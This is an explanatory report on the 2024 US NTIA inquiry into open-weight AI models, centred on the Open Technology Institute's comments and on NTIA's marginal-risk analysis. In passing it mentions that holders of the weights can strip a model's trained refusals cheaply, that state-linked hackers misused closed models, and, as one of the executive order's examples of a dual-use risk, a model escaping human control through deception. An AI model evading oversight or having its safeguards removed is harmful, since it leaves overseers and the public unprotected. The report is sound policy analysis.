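# Prem Trivedi, the Open Technology Institute and the 2024 US inquiry into open-weight AI models

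## February and March 2024: what the government asked, and who answered

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how the government should treat powerful AI models that anyone can download and run. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) answered for the Open Technology Institute (OTI), a programme of the think tank New America. In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, they argued that the benefits of such models outweigh the risks and that open and closed models should face common rules. NTIA took a more guarded position in its July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluding that the evidence was not enough to justify either restricting these models or promising never to restrict them.

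### What the release of weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Some developers keep the weights private and let outsiders use the model, if at all, through a website or a programming interface. The model behind ChatGPT is closed in this way. Other developers, including Meta, Google, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, have published the weights of some of their models, though not always of their most advanced ones. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, and NTIA calls the powerful ones "open foundation models". A foundation model is one that people can adapt to many different tasks.

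Anyone who has a model's weights can change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than building a model from nothing, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 series cost around $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of chip time at February 2024 cloud prices. People who hold the weights can also remove a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests and pass the altered copy on. Users get round the safeguards of closed models too, but the developers of those models can screen what goes in and out. NTIA judged that such countermeasures do not work reliably on a model whose weights are public.

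Developers also cannot take the weights back, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep and share them even if the hosting site deletes its copy. Mistral released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that passes data directly between users, so no single party controls the distribution. Developers can set conditions on who may use a model and for what, but they have trouble enforcing them, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in March 2023.

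The developer also usually cannot see what people do with the model. A hospital or a bank can run it on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company, which is one of the main practical attractions of open weights, but a criminal gets the same privacy. Very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, and Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that companies hosting open models know which ones their customers use. A developer could therefore arrange some monitoring with those companies, though not for models that people run on their own computers.

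### The executive order and NTIA's questions

The inquiry came out of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 of the order put the problem in a sentence: publishing weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, which ran out on 26 July 2024, to consult the public and send him a report with recommendations. The work fell to NTIA. (President Trump rescinded the whole order on 20 January 2025, a date that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives in passing, but by then NTIA had long since reported.)

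Section 4.6 applies only to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines narrowly. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (here, weights) and can be used across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

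The size threshold is a poor fit for the subject. NTIA conceded in its report that many highly capable open-weight models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fall outside the definition, and that newer small models can match older large ones. Some of the best-documented harm from open weights comes from image generators that run on a laptop or even a phone, which are unlikely to have tens of billions of parameters.

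NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 26 February and allowed 30 days for replies. It contained nine numbered questions, most with several parts; Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counted over 50 in all. NTIA asked what "open" and "widely available" should mean, and how long open models take to match the performance of closed ones. It asked how the risks of public weights compare with those of private weights, other software and existing sources of information, and what the benefits are for competition, research, safety and national security. It also asked which tests reveal the risks of a release, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already out. On law and policy, it asked about the lessons of open-source software and the responsibilities of hosting sites.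 The order had used computing power as a warning sign, with a cutoff of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and NTIA asked whether a number of that sort would remain useful.

OTI addressed five of the nine questions, those on definitions, risks, benefits, technical safeguards and planning for an uncertain future. It filed on 27 March, the deadline. NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments.

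### The gradient of openness and marginal risk

Two ideas recurred throughout the consultation, and OTI's filing relies on both. One is the gradient of openness. A developer can publish or withhold the weights, code, training data and documentation separately, and can attach a licence that limits what users may do. It can also give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages. "Open" and "closed" are therefore the ends of a range with many positions in between, which OTI illustrated with its own table.

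The gradient of openness is a better guide to the benefits of open models, many of which grow as developers share more, than to the risks of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues knew the gradient well but sorted models into just two groups, by whether the weights are widely available. They called this division reductive but useful, because many of the dangers that people attribute to open models begin when the developer irreversibly gives up exclusive control. Publishing the training data as well makes a model more transparent, but the developer still cannot take back the weights.

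The other idea is marginal risk, the risk an open-weight model adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology such as search engines. Suppose a fraudster wants to send emails that pass for messages from a bank. With a search engine, he can find genuine bank emails and old scams and slowly adapt the wording by hand. A closed model would write the messages in seconds. It might refuse, or its developer might notice the pattern and shut his account, although he may well get through if he presents the job as ordinary marketing. An open-weight model would write them just as fast, with no developer monitoring him or able to shut his account. Its marginal risk is only the additional fraud it makes possible beyond the other two methods. Spam filters reduce that risk further, since they catch suspicious mail whether a person or a machine wrote it.

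Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then establishes how much of the harm already occurs without open models and what defences exist, before looking for evidence that open models make things worse. The last steps are to estimate how easily defenders could adapt and to state the assumptions. The group checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete by this standard. Several had shown that a model could assist with something harmful but had not assessed how much easier the model made it. Accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, was already on the internet.

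The procedure does not always favour openness. The group found a low marginal risk, as of February 2024, for the automated search for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. This finding explicitly assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The group found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people without any skill make them of a specific person, and the developers had no way to stop them.

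Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that a study too incomplete to show that open models add risk does not show that they add none. They also wrote that their framework has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and cannot address dangers nobody has anticipated. OTI's verdict that the benefits are greater "on balance" therefore needs support beyond the marginal-risk method it recommended.

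NTIA was already receptive to both concepts. Its request for comment used the term "gradients" of openness, and its administrator, Alan Davidson, endorsed both concepts in a speech on 22 March, five days before the deadline. Trivedi and Meysenburg quoted him with approval.

### OTI and the letter to the Commerce Secretary

OTI describes its purpose as equitable access to digital technology for every community, and it promotes technology that is "both open and secure", so it came to the inquiry with a long-standing preference for openness. Prem M. Trivedi was its policy director at the time; New America's *Who We Are* now lists him as OTI's director. He is a lawyer. According to American University Washington College of Law's profile *Prem M. Trivedi*, he had worked at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency concerned with counterterrorism and civil liberties,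 and then as a public policy adviser at Meta from December 2018 to February 2022. Meta later became one of the most prominent publishers of open-weight models, but his job there concerned privacy, and he left about a year before the company released its first LLaMA model. His co-author, Nat Meysenburg, is an OTI technologist who works on privacy, digital security and surveillance and who, according to New America, spent a decade as a consultant in systems administration, networking and software before joining.

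On 25 March, two days before the filing, OTI and 46 other organisations and academics sent a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised it with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group (Mozilla, 2024). The 23 organisations that signed do not often agree with one another, and include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge, the free-market R Street Institute, the technology-industry group Chamber of Progress, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Federation of American Scientists.

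The signers told Raimondo that open models can benefit society and that policy should sustain those benefits. They asked her to base any policy on clear evidence of marginal risk and to tailor measures to well-defined risks. They were particularly worried about export controls, because an under secretary at the department had said in December 2023 that his team was discussing large language models. They warned that broad controls on weights could damage the economy, prove impractical and perhaps violate the First Amendment. For the constitutional argument, they relied on court cases from 1999 and 2000 about encryption software, in which judges treated source code as protected speech, though the court in the earlier case later withdrew its opinion. Those cases leave open whether weights, which people cannot read as they read code, deserve the same protection.

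The letter is limited evidence of support for OTI's position. The signers wrote that they did not claim openness was always beneficial, and they did not say that the benefits outweigh the risks, which OTI said two days later. The letter is also not independent confirmation of the marginal-risk argument, because eight of its 24 academic signers had co-written the Kapoor paper, as had Kevin Bankston, the letter's contact at the Center for Democracy & Technology.

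Trivedi issued his own statement the same day in the Open Technology Institute's *OTI Joins Civil Society Organizations and Academics* (2024), emphasising market power. He saw a rise of closed models and "increased concentrations of power in the hands of a few leading companies", and he feared a repeat of the internet's history, in which early openness gave way to services dominated by a few large firms. He wanted open models to flourish alongside proprietary ones, but did not ask the government to favour them.

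### The other commenters

Business was well represented among the 332 comments. The Software & Information Industry Association, which has about 375 member companies, submitted its *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment* (2024), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also commented. Among the think tanks, the Center for Data Innovation opposed restrictions on open models, while the Center for a New American Security, which specialises in defence and national security, submitted a more cautious analysis. Some experts whose views NTIA considered worried most that untraceable copies of a model could reach people who want to build weapons, a danger that would grow as models became better at helping with laboratory work. NTIA reported that commenters generally accepted marginal risk as the right test. They disagreed about how much risk there was and how much evidence the government should need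 before it acted.

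## March 2024: OTI's case for openness and its answer on misuse

OTI's filing of 27 March compares open and closed models on five US policy aims: cybersecurity, foreign policy, public accountability, economic growth and the welfare of local communities. Trivedi and Meysenburg began with definitions because their main proposal of common rules for all models rests partly on the claim that nobody can draw a firm line between open and closed.

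### The table of openness

The two authors sorted some well-known models into four groups, from most open to most closed. They said a developer can also share information about a model's later effects, such as harmful uses and plans to prevent them.

| What the developer shares | OTI's examples |
|---|---|
| Code, weights, and information about training and later effects | Mixtral, LLaMA |
| Code, but neither weights nor information about training | Grok |
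| Public access to the finished model and some information about it, but no code or weights | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Little or nothing, because the company keeps the model for its own use | Internal systems, such as those that manage warehouses |

OTI called the top two groups "open models", though it preferred the first. Its category is therefore wider than NTIA's, which covered only models with public weights, and its verdict on benefits and risks also applies to models that were not the inquiry's main subject.

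OTI concluded that the law should not attach different duties to the labels, because even a handful of models was difficult to sort. Companies use "open" and "open source" to suit themselves, and the dispute over what the terms mean may last for years. OTI quoted at length from *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023), which gives Llama 2 as an example. Meta called the model open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, said it was not.

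The table has at least one mistake, which concerns Grok-1's weights. On 17 March, ten days before the filing, Elon Musk's AI company xAI announced in *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) that it was publishing them. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, listed Grok-1 among the models with released weights in its response to NTIA. OTI was right about the training, since xAI described the data only as "a large amount of text data". Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, remarked on how little that disclosed. OTI's table has no row for a model like Grok-1, which had open code and weights but almost no information about its training.

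The top row is also doubtful, because OTI gave no evidence that the developers of Mixtral and LLaMA had been transparent about training. Kapoor and colleagues, whom OTI cited elsewhere, warned that publishing weights does not guarantee any disclosure about the training data, and noted that developers of open models do not commonly release that data.

OTI added a footnote saying that the difficulty of placing Mixtral and LLaMA on a simple chart "perfectly makes the point" about regulation. It has a reasonable argument for those two models, because transparency about training is a matter of degree. Its mistake about Grok does not support the point. Whether the public can download a model's weights is a question of fact, which xAI had answered in one sentence, and OTI had missed the announcement. OTI's inference is sound against a law that depends on the words "open source" or on an overall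 openness score, but weak against a law that depends on public weights, the dividing line in the executive order. Even that line is unclear at the edge, since NTIA had asked whether weights become "widely available" when 10,000 organisations have them or when a million do, but a model that anyone can download counts as open under either figure.

Widder and colleagues give a better reason for common rules. They observed that large technology companies lobbied for broad exemptions for open-source AI in the European Union's AI Act. If calling a model open source brings an exemption, companies have a motive to use the label, and common rules would remove that motive.

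### What OTI expected from openness

OTI based most of its case for the benefits of openness on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. Independent researchers can look for flaws in the code and report them to people who can fix them. If the original developers lose interest, others can take over the repairs. The Department of Defense relies heavily on open-source components, even in weapons systems. OTI added that the security benefit depends on rigorous vetting.

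Weights are harder to inspect than code. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, but nobody can find a model's faults by reading billions of numbers. Widder and colleagues pointed out that even with a model's code and documentation, a reader cannot know exactly how it will perform in a given setting. Researchers have to run the model and experiment on it. Many of those experiments require the weights, so outside scrutiny remains a benefit of open-weight models, but the record of open-source software is a poor guide to how well that scrutiny will work.

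OTI's most concrete point on accountability concerned people who want to contest an automated decision. Someone refused a benefit by a government system may need to know the system's criteria and the data behind it. OTI quoted a March 2024 paper in which Susan Landau, James Dempsey and colleagues argued that good documentation could sometimes be enough, but that in other cases an expert would have to examine the code and data. The applicant would learn very little from published weights alone. OTI also hoped that disclosures by open developers would press their closed competitors to disclose more, an effect it described as theoretical. There was some evidence for the first part of this idea, that open developers disclose more. Stanford HAI (2024), in a comment of the same date, reported that developers of major open models had been more transparent than closed developers on nine of 13 dimensions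 in a 2023 index.

OTI's case for the economic benefits relied on a January 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues at Harvard Business School, which valued open-source software at $8 trillion. The economists estimated what companies would have to spend if open-source software did not exist and each company had to build its own replacement. Writing the most widely used programs once would cost only about $4 billion. The total reaches trillions because it counts that expense again for every company that uses them. Companies would probably spend less than that, since many would buy a shared product instead. Luis Villa of the software company Tidelift nevertheless thought the figure too low, because it left out operating systems and apparently web browsers. OTI acknowledged that the estimate could be too high or too low, and said that even a quarter of it would be impressive.

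The estimate shows how valuable a freely shared technology can become, but it does not measure the value of open-weight models. Large models are free to copy, but unlike most open-source software, they are expensive to run. Grok-1 was a 318-gigabyte file, and Willison thought it would need about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. Volunteers working in their evenings can write a useful program but cannot train a leading model. Widder and colleagues argued on these grounds that people were wrongly applying the promises of open-source software to AI. The comparison works better for small models, which people can run and adapt on computers they already own.

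OTI's examples of community benefits have a similar weakness, because none of them is an AI model. They include OpenCellular, a project that shared software and hardware designs so that places without mobile coverage could start their own networks. The others are free programming languages, which a beginner can learn on equipment costing less than $100, and public data that let researchers map city trees or study rural health care. Stanford HAI had a closer example, a language model for Thai, which shows what people can do for a language when they are free to adapt somebody else's model.

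### The concession on concentrated power

OTI began its filing by warning about the power of a few leading companies. Yet it accepted, citing Widder and colleagues, that open models will struggle to increase competition in computing power and specialised chips, though they may do so in other parts of the industry. A start-up that adapts a free model usually still has to rent the machines from a large company. Stanford HAI agreed. OTI's best evidence that smaller companies could compete at all was an open model that Databricks, a data company, announced on the day of the filing. The model outperformed Llama 2 and Mixtral.

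Widder and colleagues had gone further, arguing that large companies can use openness to strengthen their position, because outside developers improve a company's models without pay and build on its tools until those tools become the standard. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), Widder, Whittaker and West still complained that claims about open AI often distract from the concentration of the industry. OTI did not answer this argument. It could have replied that a ban on publishing weights would leave the same companies at least as powerful, which seems likely. But that reply would support only the claim that restrictions do not cure concentration, and OTI had presented openness as a way to "counter or at least offset" it.

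### Disinformation, abuse images and computing power

OTI urged officials to describe misuse in terms of harms they could foresee and measure. It feared that vague talk of "safety" would otherwise frighten legislators into exaggerating the risks of openness and neglecting its benefits.

OTI applied this standard first to disinformation. Propagandists can use closed image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3, or Photoshop, so fake images are not evidence against open models in particular. OTI also quoted Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the marginal-risk paper, who had written that the cost of producing disinformation is not what keeps campaigns from succeeding. If they are right, making disinformation cheaper to produce adds little harm, whether the model is open or closed.

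OTI came to the opposite conclusion about computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. It cited a 2023 study by David Thiel and colleagues, who found that models based on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, were contributing to the spread of these images. They expected that realistic images could produce hundreds of thousands of reports and overwhelm the police and child-protection groups, whose investigators would first have to work out whether the child in each picture was real. Kapoor and colleagues had found this study to be the only complete one on misuse. OTI called the harms grave and admitted it knew of no decisive solution.

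OTI deserves credit for the admission, because it accepted evidence against open models when that evidence met its standard. But none of its four recommendations deals with abuse material, and it did not mention sexual images of adults made without their consent, for which Kapoor and colleagues had also found a considerable marginal risk. Stanford HAI discussed both and suggested that the best places to intervene might be downstream of the weights.

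OTI also objected to using computing power as a measure of danger. Developers learn to train better models with less computation, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. A developer with bad intentions could stay just below the threshold, and a criminal could look for a capable model there, where safeguards might be weaker. OTI quoted Rishi Bommasani, the marginal-risk paper's other lead author, who had found no demonstration that computing power reliably predicts the results of risk tests. OTI asked for better measures but did not propose any.

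A threshold can, however, be used only to decide which developers must run tests. OpenAI (2024), in its own comment to NTIA, proposed that developers assess catastrophic risks when a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create. Such models are likely to be the most capable, and the assessment would add little to the cost. A threshold used this way can be fairly crude and still be useful, though some developers might try to stay under it.

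### State hackers and ChatGPT

OTI wrote that hostile governments were already weaponising closed models such as the one behind ChatGPT. It also wrote that these governments had little need of open American models, because North Korea, Iran and China could train their own and would distrust code from the United States. OTI cited only Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) for both claims.

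Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly reported on 14 February that five hacking groups with links to governments were using OpenAI's models. Two of the groups were Chinese, and the others were Russian, Iranian and North Korean. The Russian group, part of military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar. The Iranian group generated phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. The North Korean group looked for experts on defence and drafted the sort of material it sends to its targets. When one of the Chinese groups asked for help with code that seemed malicious, the model refused.

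OpenAI closed the accounts. "Weaponise" is a strong word for what the groups achieved, since Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that used the models, only "early-stage, incremental moves". In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI said its models offered hackers limited help beyond what they could get from public tools that did not use AI.

OTI saw the episode as proof that closed models don't guarantee against misuse. OpenAI argued nearly the opposite in its comment to NTIA, saying it could stop the hackers only because the model was closed. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the model on their own hardware without any contact with the company. NTIA noted that adversaries might choose closed models even when open ones are available.

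All three observations can be true. But assessing marginal risk requires comparing open and closed models, and OTI left out the area where they differ most. It showed that hackers misuse closed models but did not consider what a developer can do about misuse afterwards. OpenAI had a commercial interest in its answer, and it did not show that losing their accounts had hindered the hackers, who may have opened new ones or moved to another model. Still, OpenAI's basic point about control is correct.

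OTI could have made a stronger argument from the same evidence. If the models gave the hackers so little help, being able to cut them off mattered little in early 2024. OpenAI wrote that the difference in safeguards then had "limited consequences", because even its most capable models were not especially risky. That supports OTI's view of the models available then, but it doesn't show that more capable models would be safe.

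The claim about distrust is weaker. Microsoft did not say that hostile states were wary of American models, and its evidence points the other way. A hacker who types questions into an American company's website shows that company what he is working on, and he would be far less exposed if he ran a downloaded model on his own machine. OTI argued that the Chinese government would fear hidden security flaws and would want more control than an open American model allows, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to suit their needs. A state that can build its own model may also prefer to save the money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described users, apparently from China, who had used, or tried to use, American models in connection with a surveillance operation.

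### Weapons and the irreversibility of release

OTI did not discuss biological or chemical weapons or the fact that a release is permanent, although NTIA had asked about threats to public health and about regaining control of weights. Help with making weapons was also the first danger the executive order listed. OTI had not set out to answer every question, but it still judged the overall balance of benefits and risks.

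OTI had favourable evidence available. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet to people gathering information for a biological attack. They also noted that information might not be the main obstacle to such an attack. OTI could have included biological risks and still argued from marginal risk that the case for restrictions was unproven, as Stanford HAI did in its much shorter comment.

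Irreversibility is a more serious omission, because it makes a mistaken release more harmful. Suppose a developer discovers, six months after release, that its model gives real help to people making a nerve agent. The developer can block the requests or withdraw the model that day if it is closed, but if the weights are public, the model remains available as long as anyone keeps a copy. Even a small chance of such a discovery is therefore a stronger reason against publishing the weights than against offering the same model through a website.

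The permanence of public weights is a benefit as well as a danger, because researchers can keep using them to repeat their experiments. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and researchers who relied on those models can no longer do this. OTI did not make this argument either.

OTI's claim that the benefits outweigh the risks is therefore broader than its argument supports. The claim is plausible for the models of March 2024 and the harms OTI examined, except for abuse images, where OTI conceded that open models were doing measurable damage. The filing does not support extending the claim to more capable models.

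### The four recommendations

OTI thought it might be too early for highly prescriptive rules on any foundation model, and its recommendations were general. The first was that NTIA and other agencies should study marginal risk and describe observable harms precisely. The word "observable" is a problem if officials take it to mean harm that has already happened, because the weights will have been released by then.

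OTI's second recommendation was a common baseline of requirements for all foundation models, instead of heavier burdens on certain open ones. It wanted the baseline to push developers towards openness about training and later effects, but it did not draft the requirements. Whether the rules treated open and closed developers equally would depend on the details. Both could test a model before release, but a duty to watch for abuse and suspend the abusers would be routine for a closed developer and close to impossible for one whose model runs on other people's computers. Even a common duty to test can require different work from different developers. OpenAI also favoured assessing the most expensive models however the developer meant to release them, but it added that tests for an open release should include ways in which a malicious user might fine-tune the model.

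The third recommendation was to weigh foreign policy broadly before restricting open models on security grounds. OTI worried that restrictions would give an economic advantage to countries that allowed open models and would separate the United States from partners such as the EU, India, Brazil and Japan. It therefore advised against treating open models differently from others. But the EU's AI Act partly exempts open models from obligations that apply to other models, so matching it would require the United States to treat open models differently, though more leniently. OTI also wanted intelligence agencies and companies to keep studying how foreign governments misuse models at every level of openness.

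Finally, OTI asked the government to consider open models when deciding who should pay for harm caused by insecure software. Under the White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, officials were to consult on how to divide that liability between developers and the people who use their code. OTI didn't propose a division, but it quoted Villa's warning that volunteers who maintain open-source software may ignore new requirements, or give up the work, if the requirements don't fit their interests and time. That is a good reason to protect small teams that adapt a model for local use, but a much weaker reason to protect Meta or xAI.

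## July 2024: what NTIA accepted from OTI's case and what it did not

On 30 July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government leave developers free to publish model weights for now, as OTI wanted, and watch for signs of danger. Its reasons differed from OTI's. The agency concluded that the evidence could not definitively establish either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future".

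OTI had argued that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks. NTIA declined to say whether they do. It wrote that models were changing too fast for anyone to work out the overall balance, or even the balance on narrower questions such as whether open weights help attackers more than defenders.

The agency chose to let publication continue in the meantime, mainly because a ban would have stopped researchers and regulators from learning about the models. That choice is harder to reverse than a ban would have been, because a government cannot recall weights once they are published.

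### Three comparisons

NTIA agreed with OTI that marginal risk was the right measure. Kapoor and colleagues had compared open models with closed ones and with existing technology, and NTIA added a comparison with weights that are already public. It counted a risk or benefit as marginal only under three conditions:

1. Its size differs between models with public weights and comparable closed models.
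2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including search engines and AI models too small to meet the definition.
3. It comes from future releases, beyond what the weights already in circulation make possible.

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model that writes malicious software. If closed models write it just as readily for criminals, the risk fails the first condition. If free hacking tools work equally well, it fails the second. If last year's open model can write it too, the risk fails the third, because criminals could still use the old model if the new one were withheld. Only harm beyond what these alternatives already allow is a reason to restrict the new weights.

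The third condition makes sense for restrictions on weights, which work best before a release. But each new model might add only a little danger to the one before, so a long series of releases could pass the test while the total danger grew. NTIA did warn against a related mistake, writing that the test does not mean it is "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" whenever equally unsafe systems exist.

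NTIA also admitted that evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release, when it is too late to withdraw the model. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and they learn little from them about the next one.

### OTI in the endnotes

Four of the report's 286 endnotes cite OTI's filing. In endnote 23, NTIA quoted OTI's statement that there is "no easy binary" between open and closed models, along with similar statements from seven other commenters, including Google, Intel and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. Endnote 30, on marginal risk, cites OTI and 16 other commenters, including Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NTIA's administrator had endorsed both ideas before OTI filed, so these citations do not show that OTI influenced the agency.

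Endnote 106 cites OTI for the point that people were using versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to make child sexual abuse material. OTI had taken this from the study by David Thiel and colleagues, which NTIA cited directly in nearby notes. Endnote 195 quotes OTI's view that open models let people learn how the technology works and adapt it to the needs of their communities. This was a more distinctive part of OTI's case, but NTIA used it only to support a passing remark about new uses for AI. Three notes, on marginal risk, scientific research and small businesses, also cite the joint letter that OTI had signed.

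### The two positions compared

| Issue | OTI, March 2024 | NTIA, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall balance | Benefits outweigh risks | Impossible to say yet |
| Weapons | Not discussed | No added help from current models; future ones may differ |
| Cyberattacks | Openness helps defenders, and hackers already use closed models | Marginal risk unclear, perhaps greatest for phishing |
| Abuse images | Open models cause measurable harm | Open models increase marginal risk, and the threat will probably grow |
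| Foreign adversaries | Threat may be overstated | Open models could aid military and intelligence work, to an unknown extent |
| Competition | Openness can help offset concentration, though hardly in computing and chips | Little effect among the most advanced models, more among products built on them |
| Research access | Outside scrutiny improves security and accountability | Weights are necessary for most useful testing, but not sufficient |
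| Size and computing thresholds | Computing power is a poor measure of danger | Numerical measures can serve as a first filter |
| Common rules | One baseline for all foundation models | Audits for open and closed models, with restrictions on weights in reserve |

NTIA's finding on weapons would have helped OTI's case. The agency wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet, though an endnote named AlphaFold, Google's protein-structure predictor, as a possible counterexample. A would-be attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information.

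NTIA was more worried about future models, particularly biological design tools, which can generate new biological information, whereas chatbots mostly repeat what is already available. It cited the Johns Hopkins centre's example of Evo, an open model that works with DNA. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The example shows how little control a developer has over what a model is trained on after release, though it does not show that anyone made a dangerous virus. Others can also remove the refusals a developer has trained into a published model. Researchers had done this to one version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without spoiling its performance.

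On cyberattacks the agency was less certain. Criminals already had a growing supply of free tools, and defenders could use open models too.

NTIA and OTI came closest to agreeing on abuse images, and NTIA went further by including sexual images of adults made without their consent. It found that open models increased the marginal risk over both closed models and older technology, because they produce so much material so quickly. This finding fits badly with the agency's own test, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, far too few for a dual-use foundation model, and its weights are already public. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from smaller models, and it argued against restrictions on the grounds that they would miss models of that size. The finding therefore gave little support to the restrictions under discussion. NTIA suggested that platforms could do more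 to remove such images and that victims could receive more support.

OTI and NTIA disagreed most about foreign adversaries. OTI had expected hostile governments to distrust American models, but NTIA thought those governments might use them to save money. Many American open models were better than most closed models developed elsewhere, and a country that used them could avoid some of the limits that US export controls on chips were meant to impose. The Center for a New American Security had told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories were training models with the architecture and methods of Meta's Llama.

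That evidence weakens OTI's position but does not quite refute it. A laboratory can get much of the benefit without trusting Meta's weights if it copies Llama's design and trains its own. NTIA conceded that nobody knew how much open models added to foreign military research. It also accepted much of OTI's diplomatic argument, that open American models could strengthen ties with allies and help the United States set international norms.

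**Competition.** NTIA doubted that open weights would change competition much among developers of the most advanced models, because computing power is so expensive. Meta expected to own 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, which NTIA estimated were worth about $7 billion, while leading universities had hundreds. The agency was more confident about downstream markets, where companies sell products built on models. A start-up with a free model avoids the cost of training one, can change cloud providers without rebuilding its product, and doesn't depend on a supplier for continued access to the model.

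NTIA also took up an argument that OTI had left unanswered. Widder and colleagues had argued that large companies can use openness to strengthen their position, and NTIA warned that the market might then look more competitive than it is. In its executive summary, however, the agency wrote that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers", a stronger claim than its analysis supports.

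OTI and NTIA both thought that fixed numerical thresholds would go out of date. NTIA gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Llama 2 70B meets the executive order's definition, but Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, is too small to. Benchmark scores do not measure danger, but a rule that covers only the weaker of the two models is unreliable.

OTI had only asked for better measures, but NTIA listed ten factors for officials to weigh, including a model's training data, its number of users and its results on particular tasks. NTIA kept computing power as a rough way to choose models for closer study. It also noted that cheaper training could support either a broader or a narrower rule. A broader rule would cover small models as they become more capable, but nobody could enforce it if very many people could train such models.

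NTIA partly accepted OTI's main proposal, which was common rules for open and closed models. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits and disclosures for both, and to compel them where appropriate. Some of the closest scrutiny would go to closed models more capable than any open one, because they give early warning of what open models will soon do. But NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models developers should test before publishing the weights, and it kept the option of restricting weights in particular. It thought officials should manage the risks of both kinds of model, though not necessarily in the same way.

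### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA considered three policies. The government could restrict the publication of weights, for example through bans, export controls or a requirement to release models in stages. It could monitor models and prepare to respond. Or it could accept openness and perhaps promote it with subsidies.

NTIA thought restrictions might slow safety research and drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing comparable models. It also thought the government would find it harder to understand or reduce new risks if it only promoted openness. The agency chose monitoring, although it warned that this could be expensive, burden small companies and expose commercial secrets. It also suggested subsidies for open models, as part of the promotion approach, and kept the option of imposing restrictions later.

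Under the plan, officials first collect evidence through audits, tests and research. They then choose indicators to watch for each risk, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. Finally, they compare the evidence with the thresholds and consider acting if a model crosses one.

NTIA set a high standard for action, which favours openness. It said the government should consider intervening when marginal risks "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". Many possible responses would also not restrict the weights. If a model helps people make a dangerous object, the government might control the ingredients, and better spam filters might reduce phishing.

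NTIA did not settle which law would allow a restriction on weights, though it mentioned export-control legislation and new action by Congress. It thought a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer First Amendment challenges than one based on expression. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

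### The policymaking runway

The plan depends on the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Officials can use that time to study a dangerous capability while its developer can still control access to it. This is NTIA's best answer to its worry that evidence will come too late.

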